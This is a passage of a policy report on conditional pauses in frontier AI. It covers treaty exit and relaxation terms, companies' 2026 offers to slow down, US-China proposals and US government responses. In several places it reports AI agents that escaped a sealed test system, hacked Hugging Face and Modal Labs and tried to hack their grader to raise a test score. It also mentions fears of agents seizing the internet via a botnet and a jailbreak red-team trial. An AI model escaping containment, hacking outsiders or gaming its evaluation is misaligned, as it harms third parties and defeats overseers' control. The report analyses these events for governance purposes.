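These dates depend heavily on assumed numbers. If inspections cost half as much, a pause with a six-month wait could hold for about nine months, though one with a twelve-month wait still could not hold at all. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the same example, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. This timing therefore matters most if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's data centres.

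Deterrence in this model is also a weak guarantee, because it means only that cheating brings no net gain on average. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would have about a two-in-three chance of escaping detection until it was too late.

A long notice period is still useful when a state has merely changed its mind, because it gives the others time to prepare or to persuade that state to stay. It becomes a problem when it also binds a state whose rival has already cheated.

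### Planning the end of a pause

Withdrawal and suspension are ways to exit a treaty before it has achieved its purpose, whereas in a planned end, members lift the limits together because they have met agreed conditions. Finke looked at nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

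The paper, from July 2026, assumes a treaty between China and the members of NATO with a cap like MIRI's on training compute. In this scenario, some outsiders can still develop frontier AI, though much less well. Members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect large economic gains from AI. They cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations.

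Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and imagines members raising the cap in steps. A good condition should track the real danger, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have some precedent, in that order of importance. Every candidate fails to fully meet at least one of these criteria.

| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
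|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Yes | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Moderately | Yes | Calm under the cap says little about safety without it |
| A joint global AI project | Moderately | Yes | States may never agree to build one |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | Well | Moderately | Nobody knows how to define "enough" |

The last condition comes closest to the purpose of a pause, and Finke sketches how members might test it. They could require a capable model that produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it. In one trial of defences against such attacks, testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. Members could instead require researchers to explain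 a model's outputs fully from its inner workings, or ask each government for a plan for mass unemployment. Finke does not endorse any of these as sufficient.

The paper instead recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply immediately for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, and win the members' acceptance. If the members couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. The plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research in 1985 and led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the convention, the plan would set binding limits from the start.

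This avoids asking governments to define safe superintelligence before they sign. But in year five, the least worried member can make the cap lapse by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke mentions letting a designated group of members approve the next phase as one remedy. MIRI's drafts set the opposite default, so the treaty continues indefinitely unless members agree to change it. In Miotti's draft, an international agency may lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Countries would probably prefer Finke's default if they expect large benefits from AI and MIRI's if they expect extinction.

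Finke also allows withdrawal on four months' notice, in case an outsider acquires enough chips to match the members' largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. Four months is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier facility, so members could leave before the outsider's was ready. If there were no such outsider, Finke would include no withdrawal clause, citing disputes over exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The Washington treaty doesn't fit this argument well, because Japan's notice ended it for everyone.

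### Why a collapse could be worse than no pause

A planned end gives members time to prepare. A collapse may release, all at once, whatever they built up in the meantime.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument about Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres, partly because more computing power could make AI easier to align. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster.

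If the deal broke down in 2033, the intelligence explosion would run about 25 times faster than without the pause. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster. A process that might have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A notice period would be useless at that speed. Each side would also have more reason to strike first, because it could lose everything in the time its rival took to cheat.

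How much a failed pause could add to the risk depends on how high the risk would be without a pause. Forethought points out that if superintelligence were already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster intelligence explosion could hardly raise the risk. If the risk were 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, a failed pause could raise it a great deal.

Plan A would deter cheating by letting each country threaten to destroy the other's data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destroying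 the data centres would severely damage both economies, and the American developers might already have copied their models elsewhere.

Forethought would start by limiting hardware instead. It admits that this has drawbacks, because software improvements leak more easily to secret projects and may be harder to make safe. But limiting hardware has a clear advantage for a treaty with an exit clause, because a member's departure is less dangerous if members have built up less computing power during the pause.

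### Easy exits and lasting limits

A government risks less by signing a treaty that it can leave quickly if its rival cheats, an outsider catches up or it finds that it misjudged the danger. An easy exit also gives it less reason to hide a violation, because a state that faces ruin for leaving openly may well prefer to cheat in secret. Finke argues that a treaty that leaves states too little sovereignty makes violations more likely.

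But a treaty that is easy to leave may collapse when it is most needed. If a new technique made superintelligence look close, members could cite "supreme interests" to justify leaving for almost any reason, and the first to leave would gain the most. Members would know this in advance, so they would plan from the first day for the pause to end.

Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), note that letting either side abandon an agreement quickly also protects the state that complies, because it can respond as soon as it detects a breach. If the rules are instead locked into everyone's chips, a state that has secretly learned to break the locks gains extra time while its rival works out how to unlock its own chips, which leaves the rival worse off than if there had been no locks.

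That favours exit rules that depend on why a state wants out. Drafters could require twelve months' notice from a state that simply wants to leave, and let a state suspend the limits within days if another member breaks them. An escalator clause could let members raise their limits in response to a state outside the treaty, so that one foreign training run doesn't end the treaty.

The weak point is deciding whether a breach has happened. An accuser that decides alone can invent a breach, while leaving the decision to the council in MIRI's November draft would let the accused veto the finding. Drafters could let a state suspend its obligations at once, but only in proportion to the alleged breach, and have the suspension lapse after sixty days unless inspectors confirm the breach. Sixty days would still be enough for many training runs above a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state could gain a real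 advantage by making a false accusation.

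## Offers in 2026 to slow down if China does, and the arguments over them

In 2026, leaders and employees of the main AI companies began publicly offering to slow down if others did too. They made these offers in letters, essays and social media posts. Some offers depended on rival companies, some on American law and some on China.

On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that a real pause would require major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

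### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training after the incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

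A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

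The letter's signatories did not promise to slow down, with or without others, and did not mention China. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause either. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. The letter therefore contains no participation condition, but its signatories were asking for a way for each side to check that the other has slowed down, which any such condition needs.

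Some American politicians wanted the companies to start coordinating without waiting for an international effort. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together. They thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

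On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak then for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

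Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

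His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
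3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second depends on other companies and the third on other governments, including China's. None of the steps is a pause. Amodei writes that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

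Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By that night, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

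The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) calls the company leaders' offers "new commitments". That term fits the promise Amodei and Altman both made to admit evaluators. In the rest of his plan, Amodei proposed what others should do with him.

### Six weeks alone, or longer by law

In late November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco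 (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

According to a Chinese trade report, *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), the training run moved from November to January 2027, and more than 100 employees moved from core research to safety, alignment and monitoring.

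Amodei also proposed a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days where Anthropic now waits 14. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company would wait if its American competitors had to wait too. Congress could meet that condition without China's agreement.

### Amodei's own words on a pause with China

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should pause "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He called the chances of such a pause "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long, but added that "we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post.

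Amodei's sentence sets at least two conditions, though the headline of Betz (2026), *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, mentions only one. China must take part, and everyone must be able to verify the pause. "Truly global" may be a third condition. Read strictly, it would let any country with a frontier developer block the pause by staying out, so it would be harder to meet than a clause naming the United States and China.

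Six days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that included China would address only the first reason. So either the December post is a small change of position, or he meant a pause that he would accept without much wanting it.

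In the November essay, Amodei also makes a promise that does not depend on rivals. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is about risk, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it had been met.

In the December post, Amodei also described an outcome he considers more realistic, a global slowdown with several causes. Democracies would slow their own companies by law. Chip export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) would slow China enough to make this feasible. China would also slow itself a little because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. The two sides would negotiate only limited measures, such as hotlines for incidents and bans on the worst military uses. Most of this plan does not need China's agreement because it works by holding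 China back.

| Offer | What the speaker does alone | What waits for others | Who has to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | No pause | A pause | Major companies in several countries, notably the United States and China |
| Employees' letter, July | No promise | Tools for slowing the frontier | The US government, then other countries |
| Amodei, September | Admits outside evaluators | Limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, then governments including China's |
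| Altman, September | Admits outside evaluators | A slower pace | Not specified in his reply |
| Amodei, November | Six-week delay and 14-day wait | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Other American companies, through legislation |
| Amodei, December | No pause | A pause | The whole world, including China |

### What the offers lack

No government could ratify these statements, and they leave open most of the questions that the Geneva Compute Treaty in the earlier example would settle.

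The first gap in Amodei's post is that "pause" could mean no larger training runs, no new models at all, or no research on better algorithms. Each would suit a different country. A ban on large runs, for example, would leave China free to improve its algorithms, while a ban on research would be much harder to check. Two governments could both accept "a pause" and find months later that they had agreed to different things.

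The offers also have no deadline like the one the London naval treaty set for Japan. An offer without a deadline can stay open for years without anyone having to admit that it has failed or decide what to do next.

Nor is there an agreed judge of whether a pause is "verifiable" or whether China has joined. If Anthropic decides, it can find the inspections inadequate for as long as it likes. Amodei's evaluators are a start, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf rejects the comparison. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company has invited can report a problem but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. (Amodei wants a law to require evaluators, which would partly answer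 this.)

The speakers also lack the power to meet their own conditions. Amodei can pause Anthropic, but he can't commit the United States, let alone China. International law requires states that have signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. That duty doesn't apply to companies, so a company that has endorsed a slowdown may still start its largest training run the next day.

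Informal offers have some uses. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday morning and had the support of three competitors by the evening, whereas a treaty takes years. A president who wanted to negotiate would also know that several of the companies had already accepted the principle, which would remove one likely source of opposition at home.

### Whether the condition makes restraint possible or excuses delay

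The case for the condition starts from the two-state game, in which the worst result for either state is to pause while the other builds. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes much of Amodei's argument about China but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. A company that stopped alone might also achieve little, since its customers and staff could move to competitors that had not stopped. On this view, nobody would make an unconditional promise to pause, or keep it for long, so only a conditional promise is worth having. A rival that also wants to pause loses nothing by accepting it.

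The opposite argument is that a promise is easy to make when its author expects never to have to keep it, and Amodei puts the chances of a pause with China at "very low". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think an industry can restrain itself when its moral concerns and financial interests conflict, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic held the sale in November.

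Two further points support the critics. The leader has the least to lose from a joint pause, which would tend to preserve its lead, and the most to lose from pausing alone. Amodei also warned in September of agents that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty months to enter into force even with all the states it named in favour. If he is right, a pause that waits for a treaty with China will almost certainly come too late.

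Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the charge of bad faith. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, and a company's head can be sincere and still find it convenient that the condition is hard to meet. Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School, who has her own plan for a pact with China, thought it fair to ask whether the companies' safety concerns also served their commercial interests. She found this suspicion much harder to maintain after the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about the race.

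The importance of China's participation depends on how long the United States could pause before a Chinese company overtook it. If the estimates of six to seven months by Scher and colleagues and by Finke are right, the whole American industry could stop for three months and still be ahead. China's absence would therefore be a poor reason to refuse a two-month pause, though its participation would be essential for a pause of two years.

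A US AI company's nearest competitor is usually also American. If it slowed down alone, Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI or Google long before it fell behind a Chinese company, and a US law could prevent that without Beijing's agreement. Amodei accepts this in his November plan, so he asks Congress to act now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standard is still "woefully inadequate", and objects that by competing to lead in safety, the company also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

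Bauschard also asks whether falling behind would be as dangerous as Amodei assumes. He asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too, and he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them all. If a lead of a few months gives no lasting advantage, pausing first is much less risky than the game suggests. But even a short pause near the end of the race could be fatal to the side that paused if the first superintelligence decides the outcome.

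### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would largely drop the condition that China slow down too. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he writes that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does".

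The two governments would still talk, and could share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models, so Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. China could also share what it has learned from four years of registering and testing models by law.

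Talks would also give each government some evidence of what the other is doing and may do, though no guarantee. Without any information, leaders in both countries will assume that the other has given up on safety to win. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but he thinks a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has really studied the problem.

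According to PYMNTS, MacCarthy and Schonander consider regular communication and information sharing more realistic than formal agreements or reciprocal concessions. They want the talks to cover cybersecurity, biological and nuclear misuse, and unreliable models, without requiring the two countries to adopt the same policies at the same time.

In the two-state game with a 5% chance of catastrophe, both states build and get −4.5. Suppose A can adopt a safeguard that lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4% but slows A down. A gains from adopting it alone if it keeps at least a 45% chance of finishing first. A selfish state should therefore accept some delay for safety even while its rival races, and a government that waits for the other side to move before doing anything is making a mistake.

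Now suppose the safeguard is slower and leaves A with only a 40% chance of finishing first. If A adopts it alone, A's payoff falls to about −5.5, so A won't adopt it alone. If both states adopt it, their chances are even again, the risk falls to 3% and each gets −2.7. Both would therefore gain from a deal to adopt the safeguard, though neither would adopt it without one.

The choice between parallel action and a conditional deal therefore depends on how much safety work slows AI development. If better tests, security and monitoring are enough, most of the work will cause little delay, and Sheehan's approach could achieve much. If making a superintelligence safe requires years of delay, each country will do far less than is needed. Amodei believes alignment needs an extra year or two, which points towards the second case, though he presents this as his judgement rather than a measurement.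 Sheehan concedes that parallel action might be insufficient, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

### Pressing China into a deal

Parallel action requires little of China, but a joint pause might require it to stay behind the United States permanently. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a deal with that result. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" (holding back China's AI development) and to drop the threat in return for a mutual slowdown.

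In the game, China has reason to refuse a pause because it would have to accept being second, while the United States would be no worse off. The table assumes a 5% chance of catastrophe and varies China's chance of winning a race.

| China's chance of finishing first | What a race is worth to China | What a race is worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 30% | −8.3 | −0.7 |
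| 10% | −12.1 | +3.1 |

Suppose China values permanent second place, which it would accept under the deal, at −6. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning, it will race, because the expected value of racing is −4.5. If it expects American restrictions to cut its chance to 30%, it will prefer the deal. Threatening restrictions can therefore lead China to accept an agreement that goodwill alone would not.

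But if the United States throttles China too hard, it may no longer want a deal itself. In the last row, where China has only a 10% chance of winning, the United States expects to gain from racing. On these numbers, it would stop wanting a deal once China's chance fell below about 26%. The threat therefore works only if the United States is willing to give it up in exchange for a deal while the race is still fairly close, or if American leaders think the risk of catastrophe is above 10%, in which case they would prefer a joint pause even if they were certain to win.

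The sharpest disagreement is over the chip controls that would make such a threat credible. Sheehan insists that the talks must not become a venue for China to offer more safety in exchange for looser controls. He thinks safety needs a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that a government that treats it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. His argument is persuasive for safety research, which inspectors can't force anyone to do well, but less so for a limit on training, because switching off a data centre stops training there whatever the owner's motives.

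Amodei would keep the export controls while also seeking coordination. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The controls protect the American lead, but if they stay whether or not China cooperates, they give China no reason to cooperate. They may also make a deal harder to reach. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A column in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously, and that the hard part is persuading them that AI safety is not just a way to hold China back. An open threat to hold China back would seem to confirm their suspicion.

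Salib and Goldstein could reply that China has heard reassurances before and that only a change in its prospects will persuade it. Whether they are right depends on how good Beijing thinks its chances are, and on whether new restrictions would lower that estimate or mainly lead China to make more of its own chips. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power. If they can stay close to the frontier despite the controls, the United States has less to threaten China with.

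### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts the condition that China slow down too, but thinks people exaggerate what it requires. Like Amodei, she starts from the problem that the two governments don't trust each other to hold back. She would leave privacy, censorship and military uses of AI out of an agreement because the governments disagree about them. Neither government gains from losing control of AI or from an AI-assisted biological attack, and she thinks this is enough for an agreement.

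She would not try to negotiate a permanent speed limit. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, and when these showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified steps. The signs might include:

- a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests
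- a sharp move towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- changes that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

This proposal combines a participation condition with a risk condition. It resembles Barten's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but earlier and more specific signs would trigger it, instead of one judgement about loss of control. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could agree on whether a model was about to escape.

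Wagman wants enforcement to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. In the game, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, a state that cheats on a pause gains 5 if nobody notices, but gets −4.5 if the other side notices at once and resumes the race on equal terms. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above about 53%. If detection also brings a penalty of 10, a chance of about 26% is enough. This suggests that inspections can be far from perfect and that neither side has to believe the other's promises.

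The calculation depends on early detection. If a state learns of a secret project only when it is nearly finished, it can't resume the race on equal terms, and the penalty may come too late to matter. To settle whether Wagman's pact could work, researchers would therefore need to measure the detection rate, preferably in trials where one team hides a large training run and another looks for it. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also thinks a unilateral slowdown would fail. The scenario in that paper combines several verification methods and begins only after a warning shot has frightened both governments.

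Penalties are the other difficulty. Wagman worked for years against money laundering and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in that field. The task force lists countries that fall short, which makes banks warier of dealing with them. Many governments change their laws to get off the list, whether or not anyone trusts them. But this pressure works best on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. The United States and China are the world's two largest economies, so each would be the main source of any penalty on the other and would also suffer from imposing it.

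Some of Wagman's warning signs may also be present already. Amodei wrote in September that AI was driving much of the recent acceleration in AI research, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that was grading them. If negotiators set the warning levels at what developers have already reported, the pact would require both countries to slow down on the day it took effect. If they set the levels higher to make signing easier, they would have to decide how much worse than the Hugging Face incident an event must be to count as a warning.

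## How the United States government has responded since 2023

Neither the president nor Congress has promised to limit frontier AI if China does. Only they can commit the United States, so the company leaders who offered to slow down in 2026 could not do so on its behalf. President Biden's administration preferred voluntary promises and reporting rules to a pause. President Trump's administration has mostly argued that slowing down would help China, though in 2026 it began reviewing new models before release and talking to the Chinese government about AI safety.

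US officials have mostly talked about AI governance in general. They have less often replied directly to a pause proposal, but those replies are better evidence of how the government would treat a conditional treaty.

### Reporting rules under Biden, 2023 and 2024

On 30 March 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter appeared, a reporter asked Biden's press secretary about warnings that AI could kill everyone. She replied that the government was already working on a common federal approach to AI. On 4 April, Biden told his science advisers that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be. Neither endorsed a six-month pause or argued against one.

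In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models for dangers before releasing them. Eight more followed in September. The promises were voluntary and did not require anyone to delay a training run.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. No model was known to have passed that threshold, and the order did not require a company to stop if it reported an alarming result. Still, the United States had begun to collect the kind of information that a treaty based on training compute would need.

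The Biden administration signed international agreements that required little of it. In November 2023, the United States and China were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in England, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. The signatories agreed to cooperate on research and testing but accepted no limits. In September 2024, the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, after pressing for each state to be able to choose how it covers private companies. It has not ratified the convention. Two months later, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement.

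### Winning the race, 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. The declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI, not for a pause.

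In a May interview, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. He did not promise to pause if China did, but he didn't reject the idea outright, and a participation condition is designed to address the concern he raised.

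The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to the House Science Committee (2026), its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, all meant to advance American dominance in AI. The third calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and tightening the enforcement of chip export controls. The plan also has the government test frontier models for national security risks through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

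Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, rejected international control most firmly, telling the UN Security Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. He put his trust in independent nations and in cooperation between statesmen. A deal negotiated directly between Washington and Beijing might fit that position, so MIRI's two-member council is easier to imagine than PauseAI's global agency. Chinese inspectors in American data centres would be much harder to reconcile with his position.

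The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. The administration therefore did not object in principle to checking whether states keep their commitments, at least when those commitments concerned biological weapons rather than American AI.

### Holding back models in June 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for companies to submit frontier models for government review before release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of a White House council on science and technology, stressed how little the order required. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him as saying that it "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime".

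In practice, the administration was less relaxed, and it asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 after the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sacks objected that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the race by favouring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained that the government's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

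These measures delayed the release of models but not their training, and none depended on China doing the same. They show that the White House will hold back an American company's product when it sees a security reason, even at some cost to the company.

### Replies to the July letter and the September call

The White House does not appear to have published a formal reply to the July letter, in which AI company employees asked it to support tools for slowing development. In September, it answered the company leaders within a day.

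Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction from AI on 10 September (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

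Trump was blunter on social media the next day. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) quotes posts in which he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote that people were worried only because the United States was so far ahead, and told them not to "kill the Golden Goose". Later that month he rejected limits on AI development in a statement at the United Nations, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

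Trump was replying to a call for a slower pace, mainly to the parts that American companies and the government could carry out on their own. He did not say what he would do if China offered to slow down too. He could accept such an offer and still hold his argument about the race, but if he believes his claim that the dangers won't happen, he has no reason to want a pause from anyone.

Sacks told the company leaders that they set the pace of AI and could slow it themselves. If they wanted to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree not to build it (Superville and Tang). In an interview with Bloomberg, summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng, he said that making products safe was a company's basic duty. He thought Amodei was using it to bargain for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sacks wanted companies to be liable for harm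 from their products and opposed a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

He has a point about responsibility. Anthropic is free to slow down alone, and it later did so by six weeks. But he also told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence while opposing the exemption that would make such an agreement legally safer. Without the exemption, each company has to decide alone and risk losing customers to the others. Liability would not fully solve this either, because courts can make a company pay after an accident but not after a catastrophe that neither the company nor its victims survive.

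In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a challenger can. But the waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Whether the law would protect Anthropic depends on details like who appoints the evaluators and how large a company must be before the rules apply.

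Sacks does accept some rules. He told Bloomberg that transparency and audit standards were a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the companies. A conditional treaty would also need independent auditors.

### Signs of movement

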